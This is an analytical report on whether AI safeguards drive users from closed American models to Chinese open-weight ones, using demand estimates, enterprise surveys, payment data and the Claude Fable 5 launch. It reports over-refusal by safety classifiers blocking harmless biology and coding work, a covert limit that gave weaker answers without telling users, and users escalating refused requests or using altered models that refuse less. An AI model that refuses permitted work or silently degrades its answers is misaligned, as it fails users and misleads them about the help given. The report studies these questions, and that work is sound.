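The estimate of σ was 0.78, so the groups were quite separate. When a product's price rose by 10 percent, its own use fell by about 7.8 percent. Use of each other product in the same group rose by about 1.3 percent on average (a cross-elasticity of 0.126), while use of each product in the other group rose by only 0.08 percent (a cross-elasticity of 0.008). Substitution within a group was therefore about 15 times as strong as substitution between groups (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 49).

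The result depends partly on the assumed size of the outside option, because OpenRouter's data don't record what people do elsewhere. Lisk assumed that it was as large as all the observed use, or half of the market. If its share is only a third, the ratio barely changes, although users appear more sensitive to price. At 60 percent, the ratio jumps to about 52, and at two thirds, σ rises above 1, which the model doesn't allow. The finding that the groups are separate is more reliable than the estimate of how separate they are.

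### OpenAI's discounts as a check

Some price changes in the summer of 2026 were much larger than those in Lisk's data. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter sold GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna at half price. OpenAI also cut its list prices three days into the promotion, so for most of it Terra cost 60 percent less than before and Luna 90 percent less. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the promotion with the preceding weeks. Use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. The price of Sol, the most powerful version, did not change, and its use rose only 1.1-fold.

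At Lisk's average elasticity of −0.78, Terra's use would have doubled and Luna's would have risen sixfold, but customers responded far more strongly. This may be partly because Lisk's products combine several models, and it is easier to draw users to one model than to a whole group. Terra and Luna had also been on sale for less than three weeks and had only 0.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, so even a small inflow could multiply their use. Still, price clearly caused much of the increase. Sol came out on the same day as Terra and Luna but barely grew until it was discounted on 17 August, when its use jumped too.

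The source of the new use is less clear. Terra and Luna gained 7.1 percentage points of OpenRouter's tokens. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers' shares and the rest from OpenAI's older models and Sol. OpenRouter combined all the other developers into one category, so we can't tell how much share Chinese models lost. The other developers' total use grew slightly, so some of the tokens that went to Terra and Luna were new demand. Anthropic's use fell while most other major developers' use rose. This fits Lisk's finding that closed models mainly compete with each other, though Anthropic may have lost customers for unrelated reasons.

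Terra and Luna doubled in price when the promotion ended, yet their daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the promotion. Most customers who had tried the models didn't come back in those six days, but the heavy users did. If this pattern lasts, a temporary discount can move work permanently, and a temporary restriction could too.

### A safeguard treated as a price increase

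A safeguard makes a model more expensive to use if it forces people to rephrase requests, wait for approval or redo failed work. Suppose these nuisances raise the effective cost of one closed product by 10 percent. Lisk's estimates then imply that the product loses about 7.8 percent of its use. They can also be used to calculate how much of the lost use would go to open-weight models:

**Diversion to open-weight models = S(open) ÷ [1/(1 − σ) − s(j|g) × σ/(1 − σ) − s(j)]**

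Open-weight models had 21.3 percent of the tokens in Lisk's final sample. Since the outside option takes half of the market, their share of the whole market, S(open), is 0.107. If the product accounts for a fifth of closed-model use, s(j|g) is 0.2 and its share of the whole market, s(j), is 0.079. For every 100 units of original use, the product loses 7.8, of which about 6.6 go to other closed models, 1.0 to the outside option and 0.2 to open-weight models. The diversion ratio, the share of lost use that goes to open-weight models, is therefore about 3 percent. It would be about 12 percent if open and closed models were not separate groups at all.

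The answer changes a great deal if the same burden falls on every closed model, as it might under a government rule. Users then can't avoid the burden by switching to another closed model, so those who leave must choose between open-weight models and the outside option. The answer also changes if open-weight models are already more popular, as they were by late November 2026, when they processed 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens.

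| What becomes more costly | Diversion with the open-weight share in Lisk's sample (21.3%) | Diversion with the open-weight share in November 2026 (78%) |
|---|---|---|
| One closed product with a fifth of closed-model use | 3% | 10% |
| Every closed model | 18% | 44% |

These figures assume that σ stays at 0.78 and that the outside option has half of the market. The second assumption matters most in the bottom row. If the outside option has only a third of the market, the 18 percent rises to about 30 percent and the 44 percent to about 61 percent. The outside option also includes customers who leave OpenRouter to buy Claude directly from Anthropic, so it doesn't measure the share of people who give up. Some open-weight models are American, so diversion to Chinese models would be lower than the table suggests.

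A bigger problem is that a refusal doesn't work like a price increase. A customer who badly needs an answer will pay 10 percent more for it, but can't pay the provider to answer a request that its filter blocks, so the model is unavailable for that task. If other closed models also refuse, as happened to Hugging Face's staff after the break-in, the whole closed group is unavailable and the bottom row of the table applies. Even that row's estimate may be too low, because it assumes that people with a blocked request are as willing to give up as the average user.

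The nested logit can't correct for this. It gives almost the same diversion ratio, about 3 percent, whether one product becomes slightly more expensive or disappears entirely. The calculation is more useful for safeguards that mildly inconvenience many ordinary users, for example through slower answers or occasional false alarms. It suggests that if a single company adopted such a safeguard, the users it lost would mostly go to its American competitors.

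### Whether the 2026 surge overturns the finding

Lisk's data end on 22 February 2026, two weeks after the Chinese share of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter rose above 30 percent for good. Demirer and colleagues' data end earlier, when open-weight models were losing share. By June, according to the investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69 percent of the tokens that could be assigned to either open-weight or closed models. It seems odd that one group would grow so much at the other's expense if the two were separate.

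Lisk's model can't explain the surge in open-weight models' share by price cuts alone. It predicts that another 90 percent price cut on every open-weight model would have raised their share from 21 percent to only about 31 percent. The rest of the surge must have come from better models, new kinds of work, or a weakening of the separation.

There is good evidence that better open-weight models contributed to the shift. Clark calls DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026, the first open-weight model that teams immediately put into real agent software as a plausible replacement for a leading closed model, and says that price drove much of its adoption. V4 Flash scored 79 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Clark also finds that open-weight models have stayed three to six months behind the leading closed models for more than 18 months. They could become more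 attractive without catching up, because once a model can do a task reliably, a better one adds little and price matters more. V4 Flash came out too late to explain the jump in February, but Tunguz finds that use rose with each cluster of new open-weight releases, including models from MiniMax and Moonshot around the turn of the year.

New tasks also account for much of the growth. Taboga estimates that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI nearly tripled on OpenRouter between January and July 2026, while use of all other models grew about 16-fold. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that models costing less than $1 per million input tokens rose from 18 to 41 percent of OpenRouter's requests over roughly the same period. We would expect this if users were mainly giving cheap models tasks that weren't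 worth doing at closed-model prices.

But substitution can go unnoticed in new work. A company that builds a new agent on DeepSeek instead of Claude doesn't reduce its existing use of Claude. Lisk's estimates come from week-to-week changes, so they are weak evidence of what developers choose when they start a project. Demirer and colleagues similarly treat their own elasticity as a short-run figure.

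Lisk's result can therefore still hold for existing work in late 2025, when a small change in price moved few users between the groups, but the surge makes it doubtful that σ = 0.78 applies to 2026. If the separation between the groups has weakened, the diversion ratios in the top row of the table are too low. Repeating the estimate with data from March 2026 onward would show whether it has weakened, and estimating σ separately for new and old accounts would show whether people who are just starting move between the groups more easily.

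## What companies say and what they pay for

Usage data and demand models measure how much work moves to Chinese models but reveal little about why. In surveys, few large companies report using Chinese models, and payment records show that businesses paying for platforms that offer them nearly always keep paying American developers too. Companies that explain a switch usually cite cost. But none of the surveys lists refusals or safeguards as a possible reason for switching, so they can't show how much of the switching is due to safeguards.

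### The surveys and their sponsors

Two American venture capital firms ran the best-known surveys, and both own stakes in companies they asked about. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. For its annual report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo asked decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model. It gave more weight to companies with larger applications and, where possible, checked the results against published financial figures.

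Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, surveyed chief information officers for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and talked to more than two dozen corporate buyers. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed executives at very large companies. They drew their respondents from a vendor's database, not a random sample, and warn that advanced users of AI may be overrepresented.

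Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) presents a representative telephone survey of German companies. Bitkom is Germany's digital industry association, and its president used the results to argue for giving European providers a chance.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment services, uses payment data instead of companies' answers. WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026) reports that Ramp has about 70,000 American business customers. Ramp's closest measure of open-weight and Chinese model use is the share of businesses that pay for model-serving platforms, which give access to many developers' models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives the August figures. Ramp also sells a tool for managing AI bills, so it benefits when companies worry about those bills.

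| Source | Sample and date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | 100 chief information officers in 15 industries, May 2025 | Models in regular use | OpenAI's o3 23%, DeepSeek 3% |
| Tully and colleagues | 495 American decision-makers, November 2025 | Share of AI work on each model | Open-weight models 11%, Chinese models 1% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, published January 2026 | Preference for closed or open models | More than a third prefer closed models |
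| Bitkom | 603 German companies with at least 20 employees, July and August 2026 | "Which of the following AI applications do you use in the company?" | Of companies that use AI: ChatGPT 76%, DeepSeek 2%, Qwen 1% |
| Ramp | Payments by American businesses, August 2026 | Businesses paying for a model-serving platform | 6.4% of those that pay for AI, 3.6% of all |

Ramp's figure could overstate or understate open-weight use. It counts some customers who use these platforms only for closed models. But it leaves out companies that run Qwen on their own servers, and WinBuzzer notes that the data also miss pilot projects, bundled contracts and cloud credits.

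In Menlo's surveys, the share of open-weight models fell from 19 percent in 2024 to 13 percent in mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures, 2025) and 11 percent by November. Tully and colleagues attribute part of the decline to Meta's Llama, which had no major release after April 2025. Some companies may have left closed models because of safeguards that year, but more work moved from open-weight models to closed ones.

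China Daily's *Gartner* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports a forecast by the research company Gartner that half of the world's enterprises will include Chinese models in their AI portfolios by 2027, up from 5 percent in 2025. A company that tags documents with one small Qwen model would count the same toward that half as one that has replaced Claude entirely.

### Why a few companies can account for most tokens

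These results seem hard to reconcile with OpenRouter's data, in which about 60 percent of American companies' tokens went to Chinese models in July 2026. Timing explains part of the difference, because the venture capital firms finished their surveys before February 2026, when the Chinese share on OpenRouter jumped. But Bitkom and Ramp still found few users in data from the summer of 2026.

The surveys also cover different companies. In December, Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that one in five German startups uses Chinese models, many times the share Bitkom found among companies in general. Andreessen Horowitz's surveys focus on large enterprises, while Wang and colleagues note that startups often use adapted open-weight models. OpenRouter's customers are probably more like these startups than like a bank or a carmaker.

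A few heavy users can also outweigh many light ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the median business on a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with $10.59 for the median business that paid for any AI. Suppose 94 companies each spend $10 per employee, and six companies of the same size each spend $240. If those six spend a quarter of their budgets on Chinese models, at a tenth of the price per token of the other models, then 6 percent of the companies will use Chinese models, which will receive 15 percent of the money and process 64 percent of the tokens.

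Actual spending on OpenRouter is similarly lopsided. Anthropic's models accounted for about 12 percent of the platform's tokens in the summer of 2026 but roughly half of the spending (Minevich, 2026, *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*).

Finally, many companies use Chinese models without buying them from a Chinese developer. The Decoder's *Deepseek topped Ramp's trending software vendors in June 2026* (2026) reports that only 0.3 percent of American companies in Ramp's data paid DeepSeek at the height of the excitement in January 2025, and that the share soon fell to 0.1 percent. Other companies use Chinese models through hosting providers or inside finished software. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76 percent of their AI applications instead of building them. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the legal software company Harvey had built its newest model on Moonshot's Kimi K3.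 A law firm that subscribes to it would probably tell Bitkom's interviewer that it uses Harvey, without mentioning the Chinese model underneath.

According to eWeek, Andreessen Horowitz found that 80 percent of developers worldwide who use open-source tools build with Chinese models. The figure excludes developers who don't use open-source tools, so Chinese models could still have a very small share among all companies.

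### Adding a Chinese model or replacing an American one

A company can replace an American model with a Chinese one entirely or for only some tasks. Ramp's payment data suggest that complete replacement is rare. Of the businesses that paid for a model-serving platform in June 2026, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic, 85.8 percent paid OpenAI, and 96.4 percent paid at least one of the two. The 3.6 percent that paid neither made up about 0.2 percent of all businesses that paid for AI.

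However, Ramp would still count a company as an Anthropic customer if it kept a few Claude subscriptions for its staff but moved most of its automated work to DeepSeek. Ramp's data put an upper limit on how many companies have left the American developers completely, but not on how much work companies have moved away from them.

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that businesses can use cheaper models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and save expensive ones for their hardest problems.

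Among the documented cases, Lindy, an AI assistant startup, comes closest to a full replacement. It said that switching from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek had cut the cost of running its models by 90 percent, according to eWeek. Thomson Reuters made a narrower change, adapting Qwen to build a model for document-review tasks that had run on Claude, Fortune reports. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, said companies don't need ever-larger, more expensive models to get useful results.

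Harvey had previously customized closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It said its Kimi-based model did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal work, so quality was at least part of its case for the new model. OpenAI is one of Harvey's investors, but Harvey still built on a Chinese competitor's model.

Tully and colleagues report that Qwen runs many of the AI features that Airbnb customers use. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called it "fast and cheap". DoorDash has also adopted Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to those from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to eWeek. Neither case shows how much work the company moved from an American model, since some of the work may have been new.

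ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026) reports that Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, switched to Kimi K3 for many of his daily activities within days of its release because it seemed "snappier" than Claude Fable. He had already been using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for his calendar, documents and email. The article describes his own habits and doesn't report that Mozilla decided to change the models in its products.

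Filters on hacking or weapons questions would rarely interrupt document review, travel support or calendar management, so these cases provide little evidence about users whose requests a safeguard blocks. They do suggest that price could make later substitution easier. Once a company has connected DeepSeek to its software to save money, it can easily send DeepSeek a request that Claude has refused.

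### Reasons for switching and for staying

Companies most often cite cost as their reason for using Chinese models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the Associated Press (AP) that it was switching to them to reduce expenses. Curt Meinhold, the founder of a small technology company, told the AP that more than 90 percent of people don't need Anthropic's best models, only "something good enough". DeepSeek attracted more first-time payments than any other vendor in Ramp's June data, and The Decoder reports that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thought cost was the likely reason.

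But companies can also save money without leaving American developers. Ramp calculates that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. It attributes the drop partly to price cuts and partly to greater use of cheaper closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Some businesses had made cheaper models the default for all employees. Kharazian concluded that open-weight and Chinese models were not driving these trends.

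An expensive model can also sell poorly without its customers switching to Chinese models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026) found that Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month. Ramp attributes this to the high price. Payment records don't show whether refusals or the recent suspension also discouraged buyers, but first-time AI buyers were still choosing American companies.

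Companies also choose open-weight models for control and privacy. In the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, large enterprises used them more than smaller ones, typically because they wanted to run models on their own premises, meet data-protection requirements or adapt a model to a specialized task. In the 2026 survey, however, executives included data security among their reasons for preferring closed models, along with rapid improvements in quality and a shortage of staff who could run a model themselves. About 80 percent were comfortable using models hosted by the developer, up from about 40 percent in March 2024.

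Switching costs also keep companies with their current providers, and Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that the spread of agents was raising those costs. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, only 11 percent of teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23 percent had done neither, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025). Even if safeguards had caused every change, they would have led only about one team in nine to switch, and many of those teams moved between American companies.

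The provider's nationality matters too, though less than companies say. In a survey described in aidaq's *Breakthrough in artificial intelligence*, 88 percent of German companies considered an AI provider's country of origin important. Only 18 percent named China as a preferred source, compared with 51 percent for the United States and 93 percent for Germany. In November 2026, 96 percent of companies said they would prefer German AI, but 64 percent would not accept any disadvantages to get it, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026). Three quarters of the AI-using companies in Bitkom's summer survey used ChatGPT, while only 6 percent used the AI features of the German company SAP. Companies' reluctance to use Chinese models may likewise weaken if those models become clearly better or cheaper than the alternatives.

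### The question the surveys left out

Menlo's 2024 survey came closest to asking about safeguards. Willison (2024) quotes its list of the most common reasons for moving to a new model:

| Reason | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Security and safety considerations | 46% |
| Price | 44% |
| Performance | 42% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% |

Security and safety narrowly came first, but the answer combines several concerns. Companies could have chosen this answer because they worried about leaked data or harmful output, or because an overcautious model kept blocking their work. The first two reasons seem much more likely. Menlo's example of switching that year was from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed American models. If anything, the result suggests that companies look for safety when they choose a new model.

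Bitkom (2026) found that 93 percent of German companies affected by the EU's AI Act expected compliance to take considerable effort. In a separate survey of startups, Bitkom found that 45 percent were sure the Act would restrict their use or development of AI. Neither result shows whether these expectations led companies to change models. The startups that expected restrictions may not be the ones that use Chinese models, and startups that use Chinese models may have chosen them for their price.

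Gartner (2025) asked more than 2,500 technology executives whether regional factors would change how they deal with vendors. Half of those outside the United States expected them to, compared with 31 percent of those inside. These factors could include fear of losing access to American models, but also local data laws. And a company that leaves an American vendor may choose a local one instead of a Chinese one.

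Surveys may capture concern about refusals indirectly, when executives say they want control over a model. These executives may want to adapt the model and keep their data private, but they may also want to be sure that no provider can refuse their requests, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Nobody has separated these motives, so the share of companies that cite control can't be used to estimate the share that safeguards drive away.

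The missing answer therefore doesn't show that safeguards have no effect. Interviews and public statements are somewhat more informative, because executives could have mentioned refusals without having to pick them from a list. Lindy, Airbnb and Thomson Reuters talked about cost or speed. This is only weak evidence that refusals weren't their main reason, because a company has little to gain from announcing that a safety filter kept blocking its requests. Hugging Face did say publicly that its requests had been blocked, but it had been defending itself against an attack.

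A better survey would ask companies which tasks they had moved in the past year and whether they would have moved them if the old model had answered every request at the same price. For now, Ramp's data give a rough sense of scale. The share of AI-spending businesses that pay for a model-serving platform rose by 1.9 percentage points between January and August 2026. If safeguards caused that entire increase, they led a net two or so in every hundred of these businesses to start using such a platform. The true effect on platform use is probably smaller, given how often companies cite price, though Ramp's data don't cover models that companies run themselves.

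## Whether refusals and safety filters drive users away

Refusals annoy people. In the most careful study of what users do next, a refusal made them up to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, but it had no clear effect for about half of the models. Researchers have mostly studied whether users abandon a conversation, which is a much smaller step than leaving a provider. The launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is a useful case because Anthropic deliberately chose filters that would block a lot of harmless work.

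### From the filter to the user's choice

When someone sends Fable 5 a request, a classifier (a smaller, separate AI system) checks it for signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic used classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic argued that this was a far better experience than an outright refusal.

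According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude apps automatically switch to a weaker model when a classifier flags a request, and they notify the user. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the classifier may flag it again if the original request is still part of it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit it or send it to a weaker model themselves. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so they can block a conversation because of text the user never typed.

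Developers who build software on Claude get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their program receives a notice that the model has stopped, which can halt an agent mid-task. A filter that causes a minor downgrade for someone using the app can therefore cause a serious failure in a company's software.

In diversion-ratio terms, much of the use that Fable loses to its filters goes to Opus by default, which keeps those users with Anthropic. Anthropic loses that use only if users are unhappy enough with the weaker answer to go elsewhere.

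Classifiers can block more harmless requests than the model itself refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers blocked 17.4 percent of the prompts when Claude Opus 5 was tested on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refused another 6.2 percent. Anthropic could therefore remove most of these refusals by adjusting the classifiers, without retraining the model.

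### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic acknowledged at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", meaning they block some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It also blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while the company built a more precise filter.

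Complaints began almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, wrote that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). When a Business Insider reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online, Claude switched to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk (The Executive Brief, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*). Silicon Canals describes a case in which a user had typed only "Hello".

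Another safeguard drew anger because it was hidden. Fable's 319-page system card, in which Anthropic describes the model's safety tests, revealed that Fable would give users weaker answers, without telling them, when they asked about cutting-edge AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that both open-source researchers and AI safety experts objected. Nathan Lambert, an author of *The ATOM Report*, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in this way.

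Anthropic apologized the next day and promised to make the limits visible. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It had chosen hidden limits because it could target them more narrowly and release them sooner.

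Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, so the strength of a backlash is a poor measure of how much usage a safeguard disrupts. These reports also don't show how many of the people who complained stopped using Claude, or what they used instead.

The filters changed several times that summer:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad filters and fallback to Opus 4.8 |
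| 10 June | Anthropic says it will make the hidden limits on AI development visible |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model for everyone after a US government order |
| 1 July | The model returns with a new classifier that blocks more harmless coding requests |
| 6 August | A new biology classifier cuts biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent |

The July classifier brought a second round of complaints, this time from programmers. it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports that a request to look for unused code could cause a switch to Opus, as could words such as "unsafe" and "hook", although "unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust. Anthropic addressed some of these complaints with another model, Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 and doesn't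 hand over biology questions at all.

Few of these dates are useful for measuring how many users left. The launch filters ran for only three days before the suspension. The stricter July filter began the day the model came back, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the return.

August offers a more promising test. Anthropic updated the biology filter in its own apps and developer platform first, and the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. If the old filter had been driving biologists away, biology work should have recovered on Anthropic's platform before the others. Customers on all these platforms could choose from the same rival models in those weeks, so a new release would be unlikely to explain a difference in timing. Anthropic and the cloud companies have the records needed for this comparison.

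### How much legitimate work the filters block

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average includes people who never ask about biology or security, and the rate was far higher in some fields. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, tested Fable 5 on fifteen exam questions in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

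| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test covers only one point in time, and the August update probably made its biology results obsolete. The test found no blocked questions in computer security, but this doesn't contradict the researchers' complaints, because exam questions cover concepts and security professionals often work with real code.

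*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators couldn't fully assess Fable because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some coding tests hardly reached Fable, and on one of them, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days to detect misuse. Customers with confidential data might leave for the same reason, even if no filter blocked them.

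Scale Labs examined conversations in which people defending computer systems asked AI models for help. The models refused outright in 12.2 percent of conversations, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 43.8 percent for making systems harder to attack, 34.3 percent for malware analysis, 22.7 percent for assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 percent for responding to incidents. It was zero for log analysis, apparently because those requests contained little language that resembled an attack. Closed models did refuse to help Hugging Face's staff analyze a log, but that log was full of real attack commands.

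A blocked user has a reason to switch to foreign models only if they are more willing to answer than domestic ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this for biology with 141 protein-design prompts. Each set of three prompts asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. Each of the 19 models received every prompt five times. The table shows how often some of them refused to work on the harmless proteins.

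| Model | Developer's country | Refusals on harmless proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | United States | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | 3.0% |
| GLM-5 | China | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.0% |
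| Amazon Nova Pro | United States | 0.0% |

Weidener and colleagues found no significant difference in refusal rates between American and Asian models (medians of 4.3 and 1.5 percent), but they tested too few models to detect a moderate difference. Refusal rates depended much more on the developer than on the country. A protein designer whose request Claude refused could get help from Google, xAI or Amazon models almost as reliably as from DeepSeek, and would probably fare worse with Kimi. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 would have avoided more than half of the refusals.

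These domestic alternatives exist because each American company sets its own policy. A national rule as strict as Anthropic's filter would remove most of them, similar to the earlier calculation in which every closed model faced a burden.

### How people react to a refusal

The largest set of user reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program to sort the rest into normal answers, refusals on ethical grounds, refusals for technical reasons such as missing data, and answers with a disclaimer.

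| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an answer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When users compared an ethical refusal with a normal answer, they preferred the refusal only 4 percent of the time. They were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. An answer that began with an ethical warning did as well as a normal one, so users seem to mind being denied help far more than being warned.

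In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated refusals even lower than made-up answers. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. But receiving refusals didn't significantly change how participants rated the system's other answers. If users of real products react similarly, an occasional refusal does little to lower their opinion of the other answers.

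Partial help also reduces irritation. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. General information without actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants' reasons for wanting the information made almost no difference. Falling back to a weaker model is a similar compromise, but the study didn't test it.

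Ratings don't show what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured behavior by taking advantage of the randomness in language models. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another, partly by chance. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case:

**Effect of a refusal = chance of another message after a refusal − chance of another message if the model had answered**

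Kireyev used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He adjusted for each prompt's content and a score of how risky it was, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Before these adjustments, users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. The adjustments reduced the gap to about 3 points.

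Fifteen models yielded 13 combinations of model and data precise enough to interpret. In seven of them, refusals significantly reduced the chance of another message. Some of the results were:

| Model and type of traffic | Effect of a refusal, in percentage points | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version, risky prompts oversampled | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version, risky prompts oversampled | −13.4 | Yes |
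| GPT-4, January 2024 version, risky prompts oversampled | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, risky prompts oversampled | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, risky prompts oversampled | +8.2 | No |

The two results for GPT-4o come from the same version of the model, so the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is using it. The GPT-3.5 Turbo users were unusually persistent and often tried again on the same model. After a refusal, 41 percent of their next messages were empty, which made the model generate another response. Of the next messages that contained text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the refused request.

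Hidden differences between prompts could still bias the results. Kireyev also describes the figures as effects on the conversations that were refused, but the paper's formula averages over all risky conversations, so the figures may describe that larger group. Users of both sites were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers, who may not behave like paying customers.

Still, the results allow a rough calculation for Fable 5. If its filters affected 5 percent of sessions and each block was as off-putting as a refusal by the original GPT-4, about 0.9 percent of all sessions would have ended early. In the earlier calculation based on Lisk's estimates, which assumed the market shares of November 2026, about 10 percent of the use lost by one closed product went to open-weight models. At that rate, fewer than one session in a thousand would have moved to an open-weight model. If the burden fell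 on every closed model, the estimated share would be 44 percent, and about four sessions in a thousand would have moved.

The fallback to Opus should make the true number smaller. But a biologist who triggered the filter every day might cancel their subscription after a week, and a study of single conversations would miss that. The biologist would also take all the work that was never blocked elsewhere.

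### Demand for models that refuse less

In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used choices from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how users weigh an answer's quality against the chance of a refusal. Closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. The researchers calculated that a uniform refusal policy for all models could increase the closed models' market share.

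This supports part of the substitution argument, because some users will accept a weaker answer to avoid a refusal. It doesn't show that they switch to foreign models, since the open-source category includes American ones. A government also couldn't easily impose the calculation's uniform policy on models that people have already downloaded. Some users also share versions of open-weight models they have altered to refuse less. Downloads of those versions are evidence of demand, but they don't show whether a closed model had refused the person first.

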